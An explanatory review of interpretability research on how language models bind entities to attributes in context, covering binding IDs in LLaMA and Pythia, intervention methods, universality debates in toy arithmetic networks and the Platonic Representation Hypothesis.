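# Whether language models share one mechanism for binding entities to attributes, and how it forms in training

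## Binding, and the tests used to find it in a model

In language models, binding means representing which entity goes with which attribute, or which variable has which value, within one text. A model needs it whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example in which Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in.

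The right answer, Bangkok, depends on two facts. One is that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. This holds in every text, so a model can learn it in training and keep it in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The other is that Bob goes with Thailand, which is true only in this text. The next text may put Bob in France, and the weights won't have changed, so the link between Bob and Thailand has to be in the activations, the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. Recording only that the words Alice, Bob, France and Thailand appear would not be enough, because a text with the two countries swapped contains the same four words.

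Large language models almost always match entities to their attributes correctly when there are only a few pairs. It is less clear whether models of different families, sizes and architectures use the same internal mechanism, and when in training it forms.

### How a transformer carries information through a text

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds to it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, compare it to a computer's read/write memory, because a later layer can read what an earlier layer wrote to one part of the vector.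 The small transformer they trained to follow variable assignments has 12 layers and keeps 512 numbers at each position.

A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores the positions it can attend to and copies in a mixture of their contents, weighted by the scores. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so without attention, the state at "Bob" would contain nothing about the rest of the text.

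Attention in these language models is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can therefore include a copy of "Tim", but the state at "Tim" cannot include a copy of "tea". So "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?" are different problems for the model, even though a human reader would say they concern the same fact.

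### The binding task and associative recall

Feng and Steinhardt generalise the example to any number of pairs. They write a text that pairs n entities with n attributes, then query the model about each entity in turn. The model is right about an entity if it gives that entity's attribute a higher probability than the other attributes in the text, so guessing would give an accuracy of 1/n. In their main version, the entities are first names and the attributes are countries. The models give higher probabilities to attributes that come later in the text, whichever entity they belong to. To correct for this, Feng and Steinhardt subtract each attribute's median log probability over all queries from its log probability on each query before comparing the attributes.

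Associative recall is the same task without natural language. The network reads alternating keys and values, then one of the keys again, and has to produce the value that came with that key. After A 2 C 3 F 9 C, for example, the answer is 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, note that cognitive science studies this kind of association as binding. They train small networks on sequences with 32 such pairs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, use two pairs. Their example is "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should be followed by "tall". The tokens in their experiments are arbitrary and are paired anew in every sequence, so memorising that Bob is tall does not help the network.

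One way to solve associative recall is induction, in which the network stores a key's identity at the position of its value, so that a later query can find the value by matching the key. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this. As the model reads A 2 C 3 F 9, the first head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The residual stream at 3 then holds both "3" and "preceded by C". When C appears again, the second head attends to the position marked "preceded by C" and copies the 3 to the output. The second head depends on the first, and Olsson and colleagues report that such heads occur in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens C and 3 are, so it works on combinations that never appeared in training.

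A network can also produce 3 without storing anything at the value. In what Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval, a single layer works out the association at the position of the query. A network that uses direct retrieval can have the same accuracy as one that uses induction, so accuracy alone doesn't reliably show which mechanism a network uses. In the ordinary-text example, several words separate Bob from Thailand, so copying the preceding token would not link them, and the model needs some other way to mark them as a pair.

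### Interchange interventions

Researchers find out what an internal state does by changing it and observing the effect on the model's answer. An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's state with the value that part has on another input. Feng and Steinhardt's version works as follows on the Alice and Bob text.

The model reads the original text, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every position. The model then reads a second text of the same form, such as one where Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. At all layers, the experimenter replaces the first text's state at "Thailand" with the second text's state at "Japan", leaving the first text's other states unchanged. The model then answers the question about Bob.

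If the model does not use the state at "Thailand" to answer, it still gives Bangkok after the swap. If that state holds the country and the model uses it for questions about Bob, the answer for Bob becomes Tokyo, while the answer for Alice remains Paris. If the state holds the content of the whole text it came from, the model would answer as though it had been given the text about Carol and Dan, and it would have no city for Bob. Feng and Steinhardt thought it implausible that a single state would hold everything or nothing. When they ran swaps of this kind on LLaMA-30b, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, the new country replaced the old one for the person concerned, and the other person's answer did not change.

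When the swapped state comes early in the text, attention would carry its new content into the later states and alter them too, so the experimenter could not tell which state had changed the answer. Feng and Steinhardt therefore freeze the later states at their original values.

The choice of the second text matters as much as the choice of the state. An answer of Tokyo shows that the copied state contains the country's identity, but not how the model connects that country with Bob, because Japan and Thailand both came second in their texts and any mark of "second pair" would be the same in both. To avoid this problem, Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two texts that contain the same names and foods in different arrangements. The model would then give a different food depending on whether it looked up the answer by its place in the list, by the queried name, or by a pointer to the answer itself,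 and none of these foods is the one the unaltered model would give.

Arora and colleagues use the same operation to tell induction from direct retrieval. They corrupt the key in the text, for instance the first C in A 2 C 3 F 9 C, so the network can no longer find the answer, 3. Then they take the second layer's input at one position and restore it to its value from the intact run. If restoring it at the position of the 3 brings the answer back, the key's identity had already reached that position, and the network was using induction. If restoring it at the final C brings the answer back instead, the first layer had already retrieved the answer directly.

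### Mean interventions and flip rate

To test the link itself, an experimenter has to change which pair a country belongs to and leave the country alone. A mean intervention does this with averages. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples of two-pair texts to estimate

Δ = average state at the second country − average state at the first country.

Any country can appear in either position, so the countries cancel out and Δ contains only the difference between the second position and the first. The experimenter adds Δ to the state at "France" and subtracts it from the state at "Thailand". If each state is the sum of a part for the word and a part for an abstract label shared by the members of a pair (which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID), this swaps the labels, and the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

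As expected, accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99 percent to 3 percent or less, and the same swap at the names worked equally well. Swapping at both the names and the countries should cancel out, and it did, with accuracy back at 97 percent or more. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the result.

Li and Webb measure the effect of such an intervention by its flip rate, the share of test prompts on which it changes the answer to exactly the one the theory predicts. In a text with two pairs, the predicted answer is the other pair's attribute, and a switch to some third word does not count. The flip rate can be low even in a model that rarely makes mistakes. Li and Webb trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models did well on new examples,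 but swapping the abstract role of a token flipped only 5 percent of the answers. Li and Webb take this as a sign that the models had found a different solution that relies on token statistics.

A low flip rate could also mean that the intervention was too weak. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), which tests whether a model represents who acted and who was acted upon, therefore first checks separately that the edit shifts the model's preferences between sentences by at least a minimum amount set in advance. If the edit fails this check, a null result is not counted as evidence for or against binding.

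### What an intervention leaves open

A successful intervention shows that the state it changed controls the answer, at least on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show how the model built that state. Feng and Steinhardt say they study how the states store the content of a text, not how the model constructs them.

Success at one place also does not rule out other routes to the answer. Even with a flip rate of 100 percent on two pairs, a model may have a second mechanism that matters only on longer lists. Experiments on two or three pairs had supported retrieval by order, but when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer lists, they found order working alongside two other mechanisms.

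Probes give weaker evidence than interventions. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property from a model's states. A probe might predict from the state at "Thailand" that the country belongs to Bob. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may rely on a regularity that has no influence on the answer. Feng and Steinhardt prefer causal methods partly because of this risk of spurious features. Li and Webb use both kinds of test. Their linear decoders show that the residual stream carries a token's abstract role in early layers and the correct answer in late ones, but their main measure is the flip rate.

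### The dispute over whether networks can bind

All these experiments presuppose that a neural network can bind variables, which was long in doubt. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that a network which represents a thought as a set of features cannot tell "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because the features are the same. Giving every combination its own feature would take an absurd number of features, and a network with real combinatorial structure would, in their view, just be an implementation of a classical symbol system. Smolensky (1990) answered with a construction in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. It binds two vectors by multiplying every element of one by every element of the other (the tensor product, written ⊗), then adds the tensor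 products together, so the example becomes Alice ⊗ France + Bob ⊗ Thailand. A simple linear operation with Bob's vector then returns Thailand, and does so exactly if the vectors for the names are linearly independent. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Gary Marcus raised the separate objection that the networks then popular could not extend a rule to items outside the range of their training examples, and might need an architecture that manipulates symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) hold in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the abilities of modern networks undermine these older arguments, though they add that the networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems such as human language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Smolensky, give more direct evidence in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.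 They replaced internal representations with tensor-product approximations and found that the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. They report such structure in all seven large language models they examined, none of which had it built in.

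## What it means for two models to share a binding solution

Whether two models share a binding solution depends on the level at which we compare them. The seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined could all have symbolic structure and still bind an entity (Bob) to its attribute (Thailand) in different ways.

| Level | Two models agree if | Evidence of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
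| Accuracy | they answer the same questions correctly | equal scores at each number of pairs, and ideally the same mistakes |
| Algorithm | they go through the same causal steps | the same intervention at each step changes their answers in the same way |
| Representation | they store the intermediate results in the same kind of vector code | the codes have the same structure, such as a label vector that adds to any word's vector |
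| Components | corresponding heads and layers do the work | disabling heads with the same role, at a similar depth, has the same effect |

Equal accuracy leaves the algorithm open, since induction and direct retrieval can both score perfectly on associative recall.

Two models can use the same binding algorithm but represent the bindings differently. Suppose both give Bob and Thailand a common label and answer by finding the country whose label matches Bob's. One model might add a label vector to each word's vector, as Feng and Steinhardt found in LLaMA, while the other multiplies the two, as in Smolensky's tensor products. Exchanging the labels would make both models answer that Bob lives in Paris. But a mean intervention, which adds the same average difference regardless of the word, would exchange the labels cleanly only in the model that adds them.

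Two models that use the same code can still implement it with different components. For example, both could add label vectors but write them with different heads at different depths. Feng and Steinhardt replace the state at a position in all layers at once, so we can't tell from their swaps at which layer the label is added.

### Comparing models that have different coordinates

Each model has its own coordinates, so we can't test for a shared binding solution by taking a binding vector from one model and looking for it directly in another. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA uses 4,096 numbers at each position and the 13-billion version uses 5,120, so their vectors have different lengths. Even where the lengths match, the numbers don't correspond, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties "second pair" to a particular direction. Leaving aside details of normalisation,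 one could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the network would give the same answers with different numbers throughout.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by comparing relations within each model. They take the inner product of a model's vectors for every pair of inputs, K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, which stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together. They also review model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and check whether the hybrid still performs well. Inner products show which inputs a model represents as similar but, like a probe, don't show how the model uses that information.

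Studies of binding therefore mostly compare how models respond to matched interventions. For a mean intervention, the experimenter uses each model's own states to compute an average difference vector for that model. These vectors can't be compared across models, but the models' answers can, because they are words. The experimenter can check whether the intervention changed each model's answer about where Bob lives to Paris.

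Feng and Steinhardt change both the name and the token just after it, because they found that the second token also carries the name's binding information. An experimenter who changed only the name might get a weak effect in one model and a strong one in another, and wrongly conclude that the two models work differently.

### Universality and the case of arithmetic

The idea that separately trained networks reach the same internal solution is older than the work on binding. Yixuan Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether different networks learn the same features. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the early layers of many image models, with similar circuits behind them. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that if the hypothesis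 holds, findings about small networks will carry over to the large models people use. If it fails, researchers would do better to build automated methods that apply directly to large models.

They tested it on group composition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the hours of a clock under addition, or the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining means doing one reordering after another. The network receives elements a and b and has to output the combination ab. Chughtai and colleagues describe an algorithm with three steps:

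1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

A group has several families of matrices that can serve as ρ, called irreducible representations, and a network can use one or several of them. For the hours of a clock, most of these families are rotations by different multiples of a basic angle.

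Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and report this algorithm in all of them. They then trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five items, changing only the seed. Most used two families of matrices, but some used more, and the families also varied. Chughtai and colleagues count this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles, and against strong universality, in which they always share the same features and circuits. In the table's terms, these networks use the same algorithm with different representations.

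Researchers dispute even the finding that the networks agree on the algorithm. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and concluded that neurons instead sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that put item 1 in fifth place, and that the network combines enough of these classes to single out the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors among themselves, a structure that both earlier groups had missed and that partly reconciles their accounts. They checked their explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy faster than trying every input. For 45 percent of the networks they trained on the five-item group, the guaranteed accuracy was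 at least 95 percent. The other networks may well use the same algorithm with more noise than the proof tolerates, but the check doesn't establish that they do.

Modular addition, the clock case, led to a similar dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks place each number at an angle on a circle. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles, and its score for a candidate answer c is

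cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/59. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues limited one such network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent with three.

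Clock and Pizza networks can both be perfectly accurate. Which one forms depends on a setting that Zhong and colleagues call the attention rate. It controls the blend of learned and constant attention. High rates produce Clocks and low rates produce Pizzas, and the rate at which networks switch from one to the other rises as they get wider. Many networks became neither Clocks nor Pizzas. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

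A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), disputes that Clock and Pizza are different solutions and describes a more abstract procedure that covers both. Each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers that includes the right one, and combining neurons with different frequencies narrows the set. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to two implementations of breadth-first search, one with a linked list and one with a queue.

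In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same disc, which results from adding the two numbers' vectors. The disc also appeared in a network without attention, so networks can share this representation even when their components differ.

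However, the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured remains. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the score of the right answer depends less on a − b, their example Pizza model is at 0.17 and their Clock model is at 0.85. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. The same will be true of binding, because many different circuits could fit a description as coarse as "looks up the attribute with the matching label".

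### The convergence argument

Feng and Steinhardt end their paper with a conjecture that large language models converge on one way of representing bound pairs. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Models from separate families respond alike to the same intervention on binding.
2. The families are independent enough for this to be informative.
3. The agreement grows with model size.
4. So large models tend towards one solution, and findings about one of them transfer to the others.

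They offer this as speculation. They suggest that natural language and the built-in tendencies of language models together favour certain core strategies, whatever the exact settings or training data.

Huh and colleagues make a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different data, objectives and even media are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models in which items from a set of captioned Wikipedia images they represented as close together. One explanation they give is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a model that can do many tasks.

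That explanation could apply to binding, since bound pairs appear in almost every kind of text. The appeal to a shared reality applies less well, because a label for "second pair in this text" corresponds to nothing outside the text. Facts about the world can explain why two models both place Paris near London, but the models could agree perfectly about cities and still label pairs differently.

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis has also weakened. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the comparison of text and images used only 1,024 items, so an item's nearest neighbours were often not very similar to it, and two models could agree on them simply because the set contained nothing closer. In their own test, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a language model and in a vision model fell from 13.5 percent with 1,024 items to 0.8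 percent with 15 million, but two vision models kept agreeing as the set grew.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of n vectors with dx and dy independent, standardised coordinates, the expected squared size of their cross-covariance is dx·dy/(n − 1), so wider models get higher scores. Deeper models also get higher scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image goes with which caption and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data gave. After this correction, most of the convergence in global structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items are neighbours,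 but not on the distances between them.

Other replies reach different conclusions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) attributes part of the differences in alignment to how consistently a language model represents different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes which models rank highest. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) supports the hypothesis for networks that learn by predicting one view of an item from another, but reports that alignment depends heavily on the training texts and on how those views are chosen. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models can't show what a representation is about, and recommends studying how a model uses the representation in a task.

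Interventions on binding come closer to that recommendation, and a flip rate doesn't rise automatically with width as these similarity scores do. But a small model that often fails the task has few correct answers to flip, so a flip rate that rises with scale may partly reflect rising accuracy.

### Are the model families independent?

LLaMA and Pythia, which Feng and Steinhardt call "two unrelated LM families", have similar architectures and overlapping training data. Meta made LLaMA and the research group EleutherAI made Pythia, and neither is a copy of the other. Both are causal transformers, and every model in the study uses rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. EleutherAI trained Pythia on a public collection called the Pile. Meta's data for LLaMA included Books3, which is part of the Pile, and also Wikipedia, GitHub,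 arXiv and Stack Exchange, all of which the Pile covers.

Some later models have a further link, because developers often train one model on another's outputs. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, is LLaMA trained further on answers from an OpenAI model. Since Alpaca started from LLaMA's weights, finding the same mechanism in both is little more evidence than finding it in one. Sharing only outputs is a weaker link, because imitating another model's answers pushes a model towards the same behaviour but may leave it using a different algorithm.

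Two models may share a binding solution because they are both transformers or because they were both trained on the Pile. This is a serious problem for the claim that the task itself, or language itself, forces one solution. The shared design and data are not a major obstacle to transferring findings between transformers trained on web text, because the target models have them too.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 arithmetic networks with identical designs and data, and the networks still differed in representation. A common origin therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, so the agreement between LLaMA and Pythia is still some evidence of a shared solution. But changing only the attention rate moved networks between Clock and Pizza, at least by Zhong and colleagues' measures. Agreement among rotary transformers is therefore little evidence about other architectures, which researchers have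 to test separately.

### From the models tested to all models

Even if every model tested has a mechanism, many other models could lack it. If 26 percent of models lacked the mechanism, ten models drawn at random would still all have it about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the ten models came from two families whose members either all have the mechanism or all lack it, they would count as only two draws, and the same result would come up one time in twenty even if 78 percent of models lacked it. The Pythia models come close to this case because EleutherAI trained all sizes on the same data in the same order. Researchers also don't draw models at random, since they study the ones whose weights they can download.

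Feng and Steinhardt also limit their claim to "sufficiently large" models. This is reasonable if the size threshold is fixed before testing. But if the threshold is set at whatever size the mechanism first appears, a smaller model that lacks the mechanism can't be evidence against the claim.

They found an exception on one question-answering task, where the mechanism was what they call direct binding instead of binding IDs. So a model can have more than one binding solution, and two models that use the same solution on the capitals task may use different ones on another task.

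## Binding vectors in the LLaMA and Pythia models

The claim that large language models share a binding mechanism goes back to a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, who tested LLaMA and Pythia models. Most of their experiments use LLaMA-30b and their CAPITALS task, the one with Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The general claim depends on a smaller set of tests they ran on other models and tasks.

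### The hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model numbers the pairs in a text from 0 upwards and attaches the number, as an abstract label, to both members of a pair. This label is the binding ID. In the full hypothesis the label is a vector, and the model adds it to the vector for the word:

state at entity e of pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

state at attribute a of pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

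The f vectors represent the words, and the b vectors, called binding vectors, represent the label. Bob's state would be f_E(Bob) + b_E(1), and Thailand's would be f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1). To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose label has the same k as Bob's. The label doesn't depend on the word, so Japan in Thailand's place would have the same b_A(1). The vectors b_E(1) and b_A(1) may differ, as long as the model can match them.

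### Factorizability and position independence

Two predictions do not depend on the assumption that the model adds the label. The first, factorizability, is that a word's state holds the word's identity and its label, and nothing else that affects the answer. If so, an experimenter should be able to swap single states between texts. The swap of Thailand for Japan tested this. Feng and Steinhardt also swapped names, and names together with countries. When they replaced the states of both members of a pair, such as Alice and France with Carol and Italy, LLaMA-30b gave the new person the new city. For the removed person, it gave all the cities roughly equal probability.

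The second prediction, position independence, is that the model finds an attribute by its label and not by where it stands in the text. Testing this means moving a state without altering it, which rotary position embeddings make possible. In a model that uses them, an attention head scores an earlier position n from a later position m as

score = (R_m W_q x_m)ᵀ (R_n W_k x_n).

The vectors x_m and x_n are the states at positions m and n, W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and R_m and R_n are rotations whose angles depend on m and n. Position enters the formula only through these rotations, which are applied in each layer and are not written to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore make every layer process x_n as if it were at another position by replacing R_n with that position's rotation, without changing x_n itself.

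Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, then did the same with the two countries. If the model matched names to countries by position, a full swap would have reversed its answers. Swapping the names changed almost nothing. When the countries were swapped, the one that moved to a later position became slightly more probable, whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a bias, probably caused by rotary embeddings reducing attention to distant tokens, and note that giving all the countries the same apparent position limits it.

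The test is narrower than its name suggests because it moves the states only after the model has read the text. It therefore measures only what the model uses when it answers. The model could still have derived the labels from the order of the pairs while reading, and later work suggests that the labels largely encode order.

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply that the model uses binding IDs. Factorizability lets an experimenter take a state with any word and any label from another text, and position independence lets the states stand in any order, so only the match between labels can decide the answer. This argument does not establish what form the label takes or whether it is combined with the word by addition.

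### Swapping the labels

To test addition, Feng and Steinhardt used the mean intervention. If the hypothesis is right, subtracting a country's state in pair 0 from its state in pair 1 leaves only the difference between the labels:

[f_A(a) + b_A(1)] − [f_A(a) + b_A(0)] = b_A(1) − b_A(0) = Δ_A

A similar difference for names gives Δ_E. The binding vectors themselves remain unknown. One could add a fixed vector to every f_A(a) and subtract it from every b_A(k), and all the states would stay the same. For a swap, however, the difference is enough:

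France: f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − Δ_A = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

France now has the label that matches Bob's. The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy, counting an answer as right if it fits the original text.

| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
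| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row of the table is the most informative, because damage to the states could explain a fall in accuracy, but further damage would not restore it.

The swap also works on texts with three linked terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Feng and Steinhardt tested all six ways of holding one term fixed, asking about another and having the model supply the third. Accuracy was at most 0.03 after a one-sided swap and at least 0.99 after a double swap.

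In a harder version of CAPITALS, the question adds facts such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to tan. LLaMA-65b answered 73 and 79 percent of questions about the two people correctly. After a one-sided swap, it gave the originally correct answer on 24 to 28 percent, and after a double swap on 71 and 77 percent. A perfect one-sided swap would turn 73 percent into 27, so the lower accuracy here seems to come from the extra reasoning rather than a weaker swap. The model can evidently reason further from a pairing the experimenter created.

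### Nearby and distant labels

Feng and Steinhardt's geometry experiment on LLaMA-13b suggests that the model's labels for pairs lie in a continuous space, rather than forming a fixed set with one label for each pair it can handle. They took a text with two pairs and gave the second pair the same label as the first, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a different new vector to each pair and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again.

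They made the new vectors by combining two difference vectors from three-pair texts, one between the first and second labels and one between the first and third. Each point on the resulting plane is a candidate label. They fixed the first pair's label and moved the second pair's label around the plane. Accuracy was near 50 percent, which is chance for two pairs, when the labels were close together, but it was consistently high when they were far apart, even at points well outside the triangle formed by the three original labels.

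So a label can work even if the model wouldn't have produced it itself, as long as it lies in the right subspace and is far enough from the other label. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads compare binding vectors, since an attention score is a product of two transformed states and could measure closeness. If longer lists crowd more labels into the same region, neighbouring pairs should become harder to separate, but an experiment with two pairs can't test this.

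### Other tasks and other models

To test generality, Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs and shifted all three labels in a cycle, so that the first name got the second pair's label, the second got the third's, and the third got the first's. This is a stricter test than exchanging the labels of two pairs, where any wrong answer is also the predicted one. With three pairs, an intervention that merely disrupted the model's processing would often produce the other wrong answer.

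They applied the shift to Pythia and LLaMA models on CAPITALS, leaving out LLaMA-65b because of the compute required. The shift had the predicted effect in the larger models of both families, and the effect grew with model size. They conclude that only the larger models have binding IDs, and see this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret.

They also tested whether the vectors depend on the task. In LLaMA-30b, they erased the labels from three-pair CAPITALS texts, which brought accuracy close to chance, then added difference vectors computed on another task.

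| Source of the vectors | What its texts look like | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPITALS | one sentence for each person and country | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | all the names, then all the countries, then "respectively" | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | people and the food they like | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | colours and shapes, as in "The square is green" | 0.71 |
| BIOS | people and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
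| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
| Zero vectors | | 0.30 |

Chance is 0.33, and 0.88 is the most one could expect from borrowed vectors. Those from SHAPES recover about 70 percent of the gap between the two. PARALLEL matters most for the interpretation because it doesn't give each name and its country their own sentence, so the labels can't simply mean "first sentence" and "second sentence". Accuracy is lowest for BIOS, but its attributes are many tokens long, and Feng and Steinhardt had not expected a vector for a single token to work on them.

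In the abstract of the conference version, Feng and Steinhardt write that the vectors "often transfer across tasks", which fairly describes these numbers. However, the transfer is within one model, so it doesn't show that a vector from LLaMA would work in Pythia. There is little reason to expect that it would, because each model has its own coordinates. The tasks are also alike in that each prompt opens with the same instruction and lists its pairs in order, so a vector that encoded only "second in the list" would transfer just as well.

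The evidence compares different models on only one task and different tasks in only one model. The tests of factorizability and position independence, and the results on geometry and transfer, all come from LLaMA models. In Pythia, shifting the labels in short CAPITALS texts has the predicted effect. This is good evidence of an additive label on that task, but Feng and Steinhardt established much more for LLaMA-30b.

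### The multiple-choice exception

Feng and Steinhardt found one task on which the model doesn't use binding IDs. The prompt lists two options, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", then gives a film review, and the model has to answer with the letter that describes it. Because the options come before the review, the model has to bind letters to options before the review determines which letter is needed. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this task, so they used tulu-13b, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions.

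Feng and Steinhardt prepared a second prompt with the letters swapped, so that A stood for "Negative" and C for "Positive". They then copied states from the second prompt into the first, starting from the end of each option's line. If the model used binding IDs, the state at "Negative" would hold the word and the label for the first pair. Both are the same in the two prompts, so copying that state should change nothing. But copying only the states at the last piece of the option word and the space after it changed nearly all the answers to those of the second prompt. These states must therefore contain the letter itself. They call this direct binding.

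Direct binding is nearly the reverse of induction. In induction, the network stores the key at the position of the value, while in direct binding it stores the answer, a letter, at the position of the option that it will look up. A model could also have solved CAPITALS this way, since Thailand comes after Bob and the hidden state at "Thailand" could have contained his name.

This experiment changed both the task and the model, so it can't show which change is responsible. Instruction training alone is an unlikely cause, because later work found binding vectors in a newer Tulu model.

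Feng and Steinhardt write that binding IDs "are not universal", which could refer to models or to tasks. The multiple-choice result shows that they are not universal across tasks, since at least one model of this kind binds in another way there. Across models, the study supports only the claim that sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models use binding vectors for at least one simple task. No experiment in the study compares where two models switch from one solution to the other.

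### Propositional probes

The original texts were short templates with two or three pairs and mostly one-token words. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) went beyond these templates in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They also examined how a model recognises that b_E(1) and b_A(1) belong together, which the swaps had left open.

They assume that there is a matrix H for which the product b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(j) is large only when k = j. To estimate H, they first erase the labels in a two-pair text by moving them to their midpoint, adding half of the difference vector to the first pair and subtracting half from the second. The model then performs at chance, so F, the average probability of the right answer, is 0.5. Next they add a small vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second, and do the same to the countries with a vector y. F rises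 only if x and y match as labels, so the matrix of its second derivatives, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y, shows which directions match. They use this matrix as their estimate of H.

In Tulu-2-13b, a model built on Meta's Llama 2, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions are enough to carry the labels. When Feng and colleagues swapped only this part of the states between two names in a text with three name-country pairs, the model swapped the two people's countries. This worked for any two of the three names, even though the method used only texts with two pairs to find the dimensions. A rival method, which searches directly for a subspace where swaps succeed, also used two-pair texts, but its swaps worked for the first two names and failed between the second and the third.

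A propositional probe uses this subspace to read facts from a model's states. Small classifiers first pick out the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text. The probe then assigns each attribute to the name whose state matches it best in the binding subspace, producing facts such as "Carol lives in Italy". Feng and colleagues built the probe on template sentences and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts. Each text contains six facts about two people.

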